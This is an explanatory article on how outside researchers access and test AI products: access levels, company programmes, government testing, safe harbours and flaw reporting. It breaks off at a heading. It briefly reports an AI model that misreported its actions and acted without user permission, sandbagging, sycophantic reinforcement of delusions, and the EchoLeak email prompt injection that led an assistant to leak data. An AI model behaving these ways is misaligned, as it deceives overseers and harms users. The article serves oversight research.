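# Researcher access to production AI systems: sandboxes, inspection of policy changes and reproducible findings

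## What outside testers of an AI product can see

Researcher access to AI systems is the practice of letting people outside an AI company test its systems. The testers include academics, journalists, non-profit evaluators, security specialists and government institutes. They look for dangerous capabilities, bias, weak safeguards and harmful conduct toward users, and regulators and the public can compare their findings with the company's own account. Some testers work by invitation and under contract, but many others just buy a subscription.

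What outside testers can learn depends on what they are testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British security think tank RUSI with support from Google, distinguishes the model from the system. The model is the trained neural network, and the system is that network inside an application with an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The production system is the version people use, which combines a model with its instructions, filters, routing, memory and tools.

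### One message through the system

Suppose a user types into a chatbot app, "My neighbours are sending me messages through the radio. Should I confront them?" The app sends the model that message along with the earlier turns of the conversation, any preferences the user has saved and, if the product has a memory feature, notes from past chats. The company also adds a system prompt at the start, a block of standing instructions that the user does not see. Claude's apps start every conversation with one, according to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one of the versions it uses, which applies to some chats with web search turned off.

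A router may then choose which of several models will answer. In August 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described a router that chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. The next month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that sensitive or emotional conversations might now switch models from one message to the next. The radio question could therefore have gone to a different model from the greeting before it. The trade-news site Storyboard18 reported that by December OpenAI had removed automatic switching for free users, on the grounds that its newer default model could handle such conversations.

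Paying ChatGPT users now choose a thinking level, and often a model, but ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT moves subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance.

The chosen model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and sampling settings control how random each choice is. It may also call a tool, such as web search, and the results become part of its input. Filters, often smaller models called classifiers, check the user's message, the reply or both, and can block either. Finally, the app formats the text for the screen.

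These parts affect one another. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report on file. A tester who examined only the model would find a reasonable answer to the input it received.

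### The same system from three positions

A tester can access the system through the consumer app, through the application programming interface (API) for developers, or from inside the company. The API lets a programmer's software send text directly to a named model.

| Part | Consumer app | Developer interface | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | At work, mostly unseen | Absent unless the tester writes some | Full text and earlier versions |
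| Memory and account context | At work; the tester can turn some of it off | Absent unless the tester supplies it | Stored records and the code that uses them |
| Router | At work; the app may show a model name | The tester names the model | Rules and logs |
| Model | Replies only | Replies, with some control over sampling and reasoning | Weights, activations, training records |
| Tools | At work; the tester can turn some off | The tester chooses them | Configuration and call logs |
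| Filters | Effects only | Effects only, perhaps under other settings | Scores, thresholds, training data |

Testers who use the app see the real product but almost none of its workings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divided the path of a request into nine layers and noted which ones they could control. They could hold the wording, the visible personalisation settings and the tools steady, but they could not observe which exact version of the model answered or rule out hidden routing or company experiments on some accounts. Testing through the app is also slow, and sometimes against the rules. The team limited itself to 150 queries in any three hours. For business customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* lists "automatically or programmatically extracting data" among the prohibited uses.

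Through the API, a tester can run thousands of trials under settings they choose, but much of the product is missing. In the spring of 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions through the API and the apps to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The widest gap, about 12 points, was on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the apps were more sycophantic. When the team added publicly circulated system prompts to the API, its answers became about as inconsistent from run to run as the apps' answers, but the accuracy gap barely changed. Part of the difference may come from companies serving different versions of a model through the API and the app, which nobody outside can check.

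Health researchers face the same obstacle. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) concludes that API users can set up similar configurations but cannot fully replicate the consumer environment. The API also does not give every developer access to every model. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that had passed one of its verification programmes, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

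Company staff can inspect the parts that can't be seen through the other two routes, but even they may not see the whole system. Neumann and Singh point out that each party in a supply chain generally sees only what it manages. If a bank builds a chatbot on a model it rents, the model's developer cannot see the bank's database, and the bank cannot see how the model was trained.

### Black, grey and white boxes

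Evaluators describe access to an AI system as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, a tester sees only outputs. Grey-box access shows some of the internals or lets the tester fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses. White-box access extends to the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and the training records. The level of access usually depends on the tester's institutional standing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) pairs internal teams with white-box access, trusted third-party auditors with grey-box access, and outside researchers and ordinary users with black-box access.

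The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. To fill this gap, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three access levels, each combining model access, information and time, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Access Level 1 (AL1) is based on black-box access but gives the evaluator far more than a subscriber gets. The evaluator can query the model before release, read its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out), try a variant without harmlessness training and switch off the filters. The company also supplies the system prompt and the model specification, a document setting out intended behaviour, and allows at least 20 business days. A tester at this level could find out whether a cautious answer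 to the radio question came from the model or a filter by sending the message once with the filters on and once with them off.

At AL2 the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, change the sampling method, see how the filters respond and read log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. With this access, the evaluator can measure the probability of a bad answer that the model almost never gives. Suppose the evaluator requires a one-word reply to the radio question and the true chance of "yes" is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can only collect replies and asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a "yes" (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). If the interface reports probabilities for both "yes" and "no", the evaluator can get the chance of "yes" from one query.

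AL3 adds activations, gradients (the signals that guide training), direct access to the filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal test reports. Evaluators have more than 20 business days to use them. They could then investigate whether a model that scores low on a test of dangerous skills lacks the ability or is sandbagging, which means performing worse than it can. The model's activations may show a difference that its replies don't. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

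A May 2026 RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels and applied them to seven types of access, from queries and model internals to training data and computing hardware. Its table separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and the report also rates the security risks of each type. The two schemes differ on the system prompt and the raw chain of thought, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL1 and the RUSI table places at AL2, so a company that promises "AL1" has not made clear whether testers can read its system prompt. Both schemes focus on the model and leave out the router and the user's memory, so an evaluator with everything on the AL3 list might still be unable to tell which model answered a distressed user. How much of this access a given finding needs is disputed.

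### Two meanings of "policy"

In ordinary use, a policy is a written rule, such as a company's terms of use, its model specification, or an instruction in a system prompt. In machine learning, the word also has a technical sense from reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward. It means a function, usually written π(*a* | *s*), that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*. For a chatbot, the situation is all the text so far and the action is the next token. Training produces this kind of policy without anyone writing it down, and people discover it by watching what the model does.

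A model's behavior can change even when the published rules do not. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and would push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The fault lay in what the model had learned to do, so if OpenAI had released it, users would have seen different behavior even with every published rule unchanged.

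A behaviour policy is what a whole product tends to do in each kind of situation. The product's written rules, instructions, filters and training together determine it. A policy update is any change to a deployed system that alters this policy, such as rewriting a rule, retraining a model or moving emotional conversations to another model. An outside tester can see that the answers have changed but, as Wang and colleagues stress, cannot tell whether the cause was a new model version, revised instructions, some other component or a mixture.

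### Harm without an attacker

Behavioural harm is harm caused by a system's ordinary responses, without an attacker or a security breach. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science and held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Human graders marked each reply for flattery, escalation and reinforcement of delusions. In the chat app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much negative behaviour as the older GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user and seldom pushed back. Because the users were simulated, the study measures the chatbot's behaviour but not its effects on real people.

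EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025, is a different sort of fault. According to Hurel and colleagues, an attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would leak private data to an outside server when it processed the email. This fault involves an attacker and a victim, and whether the data got out is a question of fact.

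Flattery is harder to judge. The two human graders in the ChatGPT study agreed only moderately on how strongly each behaviour appeared, with a correlation of 0.41. A system can also do this kind of harm while working much as its makers built it to. RUSI's category of "model misbehaviour" covers conduct that departs from the developer's intentions, whereas Kirgis and colleagues trace the chatbots' people-pleasing to the companies' own training practices.

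### Who should set the terms

Some people think companies should run access themselves. Deep access exposes some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and the company that a leak would harm is well placed to choose the testers, build a controlled sandbox (an isolated environment holding a copy of the system) and write the contract. Others want a safe harbour for uninvited researchers, who work through the app and risk losing their accounts for it. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Still others want a legislature, a regulator or an independent body to set the terms instead of the company. The EU code is a partial step in this direction, since its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Someone can hold more than one of these views, such as favouring company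 programmes for work on model weights and a safe harbour for work on the app.

Their supporters disagree on practical questions. Many companies already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a published scope, but it is unclear whether a scheme designed for faults like EchoLeak would work for flattery. A safe harbour would achieve a great deal if most findings need only black-box access, but someone would have to grant access to activations and training records if findings depend on them. Inspecting a policy update could mean comparing the written rules, the answers or the models themselves. A sandbox secure enough for the company may leave out the router, memory and live tools that shaped the original answer, and a finding may be impossible to repeat once the product has changed. Supporters also disagree on who picks the testers and whether the company can stop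 them from publishing what they find.

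## The case for access run by the companies

The people who build an AI product know how its parts work together, while outsiders mostly have to guess. The company is also responsible if access causes harm. It can't recall leaked weights, and its chat logs hold the private messages of people who never agreed to take part in research. On this view, the company should decide who gets access, what they test and how much they see.

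### Matching the tester to the task

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how OpenAI makes these choices. For some questions, the company lets outside teams use their own methods. Before it released GPT-5, such teams tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers and carry out cyberattacks. Teams studying biology and cybersecurity could run the model with and without its safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal sandbagging.

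OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, into a serious biological or cyber threat. Testing this required a large fine-tuning experiment, which few organisations outside the major labs can run. OpenAI ran the experiment itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. It changed the final procedure in response to their advice and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

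OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on problems in their field. Biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. They then judged how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, made a more general case in August 2025. Its report, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, divides outside testing by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The report concerns extreme risks such as biological weapons, but a more everyday claim shows the difference. Suppose a company says that its chatbot rarely encourages delusions:

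- **Confirmation** checks the company's own work. Outsiders might rerun its test conversations with the same scoring rules, or ask whether those conversations resemble what troubled users write.
- **Robustness** means testing the claim by other methods. Outsiders would write their own conversations, or try to wear down the chatbot's caution over many turns.
- **Supplementation** adds skills the company lacks. A psychiatrist might help its staff design the test in the first place.

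The access a reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the review. Checking the reasoning may require only documents, but rerunning a test requires the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving testers "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data.

That rule limits both what leaks and what testers can discover. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. The gpt-oss reviewers could find flaws in OpenAI's design, but they had to trust that OpenAI carried it out correctly.

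### Who can apply now

Most researchers have no contract with a company, and companies usually offer them free use of the API. OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking applications in late 2026. OpenAI's more ambitious scheme, which let safety researchers use unreleased models, has closed.

| | OpenAI researcher credits | OpenAI early access | Anthropic external researcher programme |
|---|---|---|---|
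| Applications | Open | Closed on 10 January 2025 | Open |
| Models | Public only | Unreleased | Public only |
| Support | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | Early use of the models | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more |
| Subjects | Alignment, fairness, social effects, interpretability, misuse, robustness | New safety tests and demonstrations of dangerous capabilities | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers a high priority |
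| Review | Every three months | None now | First Monday of each month |

OpenAI announced the closed scheme in December 2024. In *Early access for safety testing*, it invited researchers to build new evaluations or show, under controlled conditions, how its reasoning models could cause serious harm. It described the scheme as an addition to its formal safety testing.

The credit programmes involve lighter vetting. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research. Staff check that the applicant and institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the programme's priorities. Successful applicants get their credits about four to six weeks after the quarterly review ends. Someone who just misses the March review could therefore wait until July or August.

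Anthropic reviews applications more often but explains less. The company reports in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* that it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It does not reply to unsuccessful applicants and reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason. It gives access to non-public models only to "a very limited number" of testing partners outside the programme.

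Neither set of credits pays for research on the chat apps. Wang and colleagues found flattery to be worse in the apps, so a researcher who relied on the credits could underestimate it.

### Contracts and deadlines

Testers of unreleased models get more access and accept more conditions. At OpenAI, they sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company offers them payment or credits, which some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

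According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, testers may use their findings in non-commercial research if they leave out confidential information and first get the company's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model, "including versions and snapshots thereof", not yet released by the planned publication date. Read literally, this means a tester who studied an early snapshot might need permission to quote its outputs even after the finished model is on sale. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several detailed reports have come out after such a review, including one on GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

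Time is often the tighter limit. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, lists published access times that Claude collected and miclchen spot-checked. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and worked on it for three weeks, but had only seven days with GPT-4.5. In early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming in AI models, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

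The EU code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such work. Many companies do not disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. Still, they weaken the claim that companies match access to the task, since the launch date seems to have limited how long testers had with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Free ChatGPT for 100,000 academics

In July 2026 *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced a much larger offer from OpenAI, free use of its best public models for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected universities and research institutions. OpenAI planned to admit 10,000 that summer and the rest through 2027. Participants apply with proof of their affiliation and a description of their research, and each may invite four colleagues.

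OpenAI's offer is generous to people who use AI as a research tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, each participant gets a year of service roughly equal to the $200-a-month plan. A year of that plan would cost $2,400, more than twice the largest standard grant in either credit programme.

The offer does much less for people who study AI itself. A biologist can use ChatGPT to analyse a genome without knowing how OpenAI trained it, but a researcher who wants to know why ChatGPT flatters people may need the training data or the weights, and the offer includes neither. Axios reports that AI researchers have made such access a central request, arguing that limited access hampers independent evaluation and makes results harder to reproduce. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that keeping the weights closed helps prevent misuse.

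Participants can still study the public app as users. But at universities that already have ChatGPT Edu, participants get the free access through the university's workspace, where OpenAI's ban on automated data extraction would rule out large trials.

### Governments as invited testers

Governments also test models by agreement with the companies. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced that its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*), so the new ones brought the total to five developers.

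By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A government can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no university has. The companies' argument for matching testers to tasks is most persuasive here, though the public cannot check much of the work.

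The rules for this testing are also partly secret. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. In August, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that only participating companies would see the details. Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and access for up to 30 days before release. The full 30 days would give CAISI about four times as long as the week it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

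Organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

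Britain had just faced that last problem. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a small group of approved partners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK institute but had given similar American organisations access. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

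Later in September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official explaining why: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to have complied. It declined to comment to *Politico*, but its launch announcement said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

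On 12 October, the British government said its testers would keep their early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that they could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

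The US centre has also come under political pressure. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and is nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

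### The trouble with permission

Critics object that access by permission can be narrow or slow, and that companies can withdraw it. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a 2024 report for the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen used interviews and published policies to examine six developers. They concluded that the companies acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Selection was often opaque. None of the six shared information about how people used its models, and the leading ones withheld their training data.

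The survey shows that companies had the power to favour research that suited them. An outsider would need to see the rejected applications to find out whether they used that power, and Anthropic still gives no reasons for its rejections.

Company-run access has improved in some ways since 2024. OpenAI reopened its credit programme in February 2025 and published parts of its contracts that November. Some invited testers now see chains of thought and models without safeguards.

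The range of subjects open to independent evaluation remains narrow, however. OpenAI's examples are biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming. For users' mental health, OpenAI cites a network of physicians and an expert council that help guide its work. Advisers can improve a product, but advising a company is different from testing its product independently.

The companies have a reasonable case for restricting access to the most sensitive material, such as model weights. Few organisations can yet run rigorous and secure tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Giving weights to many more people would therefore add risk faster than it added good research. Researchers can buy API access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models without joining a programme, so a rejected applicant loses the subsidy but can still do the study.

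But paying for access does not protect a researcher from losing it. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice has to send the kind of messages that enforcement teams look for. Neither credit programme includes a safe harbour. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has banned them by mistake to file an appeal. Anthropic can exempt researchers from its usage policy if they already work closely with one of its employees. It directs people who study jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) to its bug bounty.

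## The case for protecting researchers who were not invited

The artist Reid Southen used a paid account to test whether the image generator Midjourney plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but the company closed both and kept his subscription fees, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

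Southen was one of 23 co-authors who then argued for protecting people like him. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) begins with the companies' terms of service, which forbade users to get around safeguards or to generate hate speech and misinformation. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Companies wrote these rules to stop misuse, but honest testers often have to break them.

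The team knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. It also reported that some researchers waited for others to go first, picked milder attacks to study, or showed their results only to close contacts. These observations came from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do safety research, so they can't show how many others decided against it.

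In at least one documented case, a ban limited what a study covered. Gelei Deng and colleagues tested jailbreaks on several chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts got their account suspended. They reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

Longpre and colleagues did not think company programmes were enough, partly because applicants with contacts on a company's staff seemed more likely to get in. They feared that AI companies would use their terms of service to keep critics out, as social media platforms had. AI companies have even more control, because only the account holder who asks a chatbot a question sees its answer.

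### No lawsuits and no bans

The proposed remedy has two parts. One is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue researchers for good-faith testing. The company would treat such testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. It would also give up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and waive any of its own terms that prohibited the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was in good faith.

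However, a company can waive only its own claims. In some places, deliberately generating certain images is a crime, even for a test, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection.

The **technical safe harbour** is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. One version relies on review in advance. Universities or non-profits would vet researchers and issue their access keys, and would answer for any misuse of those keys. The other version relies on a fair appeal after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues sketched a combination of the two:

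1. The researcher registers their affiliation, access key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff compare its activity with the registration.
3. If the two match and the researcher has followed the disclosure rules, the company would normally leave the account open. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and contact the researcher's institution.
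4. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a deadline of, say, 30 days.

In return for protection, researchers agree to test only the systems the company has put in scope, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across someone's private data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

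A legal safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a safe harbour was that companies remove this clause. Without it, a court would decide in a lawsuit whether the researcher had acted in good faith.

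### The request for a copyright exemption

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 for research on bias in generative AI. The Office considers such requests every three years. Academics and security groups asked the Office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful outputs, and Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of the research.

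The Office rejected the request in October 2024 because it thought section 1201 probably did not apply to the researchers' work. Someone who opens a new account after a ban may break the company's terms, but they log in with valid details and so do not bypass a technical barrier. Software that slows down to stay under a message limit is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same filters as any other prompt. The obstacle was the companies' terms and their power to enforce them, which an exemption would not change. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said the decision was not a judgment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

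The NTIA, a federal agency that the Office must consult, wanted the exemption. It agreed with the Office about new accounts and message limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would count as circumventing an access control. Some supporters of the research were content with the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning because it suggested that common research techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own.

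The decision also exposed a weakness in the case for legal protection. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited the many signatures on a letter of concern as a sign that legal uncertainty was deterring research. The Office wanted examples, but nobody gave it one of a project abandoned for fear of section 1201. There is better evidence that bans disrupt research, so the technical safe harbour is the more urgent half of the proposal.

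Legal protection could still matter, because the Office did not rule on the anti-hacking law or on breach of contract. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue over it. The Office suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to return with evidence at its next review, due in 2027.

### What companies have promised

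Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explained enforcement to users | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic safety research, with unclear limits | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | None found |
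| Google | None found | Partly | None found |
| Cohere | Allowed stress tests if reported, but made no explicit legal promise | No | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | No | Yes |

OpenAI had added academic safety research to its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the paper, so the argument had some effect. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but that finding drew on the same 2024 comparison.

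More recent promises still have gaps. In June 2026, OpenAI invited hackers on its disclosure page to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", a description that fits a data leak much better than a model that flatters users.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published a model safe harbour for AI testing. CyberScoop reported that it extends to AI safety and to unintended behaviour that can affect security. It protects researchers only at companies that adopt it. Under HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, people who disagree about whether a researcher acted in good faith are to look to "common security research best practices". This gives them a standard but no independent judge to apply it. The standard also works better for security, where such practices are well established, than for research on flattery or delusion.

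The strongest written promise is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Companies that sign it agree to take no "legal or technical retaliation", which covers both lawsuits and bans, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. But the promise appears to protect only evaluators the company has selected, and only for work on "systemic" risks, the most serious dangers of the most advanced models, so it probably would not help someone like Southen.

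### Reporting a flaw

Even a well-protected researcher may not know what to report or to whom. In 2025, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised a plan by 34 co-authors, some of them from Google and Microsoft. Researchers would send companies a standard flaw report, modelled on those that security specialists use for software. Here is one for an invented chatbot called Lumen:

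| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Lumen phone app, version 8.2; model shown as "Lumen 3"; memory on |
| Timestamps | 4–9 November 2026, with a time for each conversation |
| Description | Over a long conversation, Lumen starts to agree that a user's neighbours are sending them messages through the radio |
| How to reproduce it | Use a new account. Mention the messages in the first turn, then send the 14 attached prompts in order |
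| Policy violated | Lumen's published rule against affirming delusional beliefs |
| Tags | Mental health; flattery; long conversations; may affect other products |
| Frequency | 46 of 200 conversations (23%; 95% interval 18–29%). With memory off, 8 of 200 (4%; 2–8%) |

The plan calls for the frequency field when the flaw is in a system's answers. A single alarming screenshot could be a fluke, but these figures show a pattern and suggest that memory plays a part. Someone still has to judge which replies count as agreement, a difficulty that Kirgis and colleagues also faced. The policy field is difficult too, because if Lumen had no written rule about delusions, its maker could reply that the chatbot was working as intended. The system field can give only the model name that the app displays.

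Under the plan, companies would also publish rules of engagement that set out what testers may do, and promise not to sue testers without evidence that they broke those rules. Companies would accept reports on safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They would also replace the usual email address with a system that lets testers report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes them. Some companies might pay for reports, though it is unclear how well paying per flaw would work for behavioural harm.

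### Flaws that several companies share

A flaw in one AI system often turns up in others. Suppose Lumen runs on a rented model that also powers a tutoring app and a companion app. A researcher who reported a flaw only to Lumen's maker would leave the other apps' users exposed, and might not know that those apps used the same model.

Longpre and Appel therefore proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle companies' requests for more time.

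A delay makes sense for a jailbreak, because attackers could use the details before every company had fixed it. It is harder to justify for the Lumen flaw, because there is no attacker to withhold the details from, and users and their families could protect themselves if they knew. If a centre applied the usual 90 days to the Lumen flaw too, it would mostly be protecting Lumen's reputation.

### Impostors

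A safe harbour might attract people who pose as researchers to get dangerous information. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. Anyone who had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. They also argue that the current system discourages honest people from studying weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

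Judging people afterwards works for lawsuits but less well for bans. If an account asks 500 questions about nerve agents, the company has to decide quickly whether to cut it off, because an appeal panel cannot take back the answers a month later.

Advance registration would help, but it would exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to protect. Under the sketch, a company could suspend any unregistered account it flagged, and would check whether a registered account belonged to a recognised research institution. Southen, who listed no affiliation on the paper, might not qualify.

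Companies also have a new reason to police heavy users. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, April 2026) reported that the three firms were sharing information to catch competitors who extract a model's outputs in bulk. A researcher who sends thousands of automated prompts could look much like one of those competitors.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that these trade-offs need more empirical study, but the danger varies with the subject. Testing whether a chatbot flatters people reveals nothing that would help build a weapon. Companies could protect that kind of work without registration and require researchers to register for work on biology or cyberattacks.

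### Researchers who need deeper access

A safe harbour protects researchers when they use access they already have. It does not provide activations, training records or a model snapshot that stays the same from month to month. Longpre and colleagues accepted that rigorous research often needs more than a public product offers, including a model's version before safety training. They described the technical safe harbour as a precondition for broader participation if companies offer deeper access.

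Where companies sell fine-tuning to the public, a safe harbour could cover slightly more than black-box work. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the customer doesn't intend it. A safe harbour could protect researchers who do a study like that from being banned. But a researcher who wanted to examine the model's activations to see why the safeguards had weakened would still need the company's permission, unless someone else had the power to require access.

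## The case for access on terms the company does not set

A safe harbour leaves the company free to refuse deeper access. Some advocates of deeper access are writing professional standards so that evaluators can turn down jobs whose terms are too weak, much as an accountant can decline to sign off accounts. Others want a law that requires companies to grant access and has a public official rule on their objections.

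### Audits on the model of accountancy

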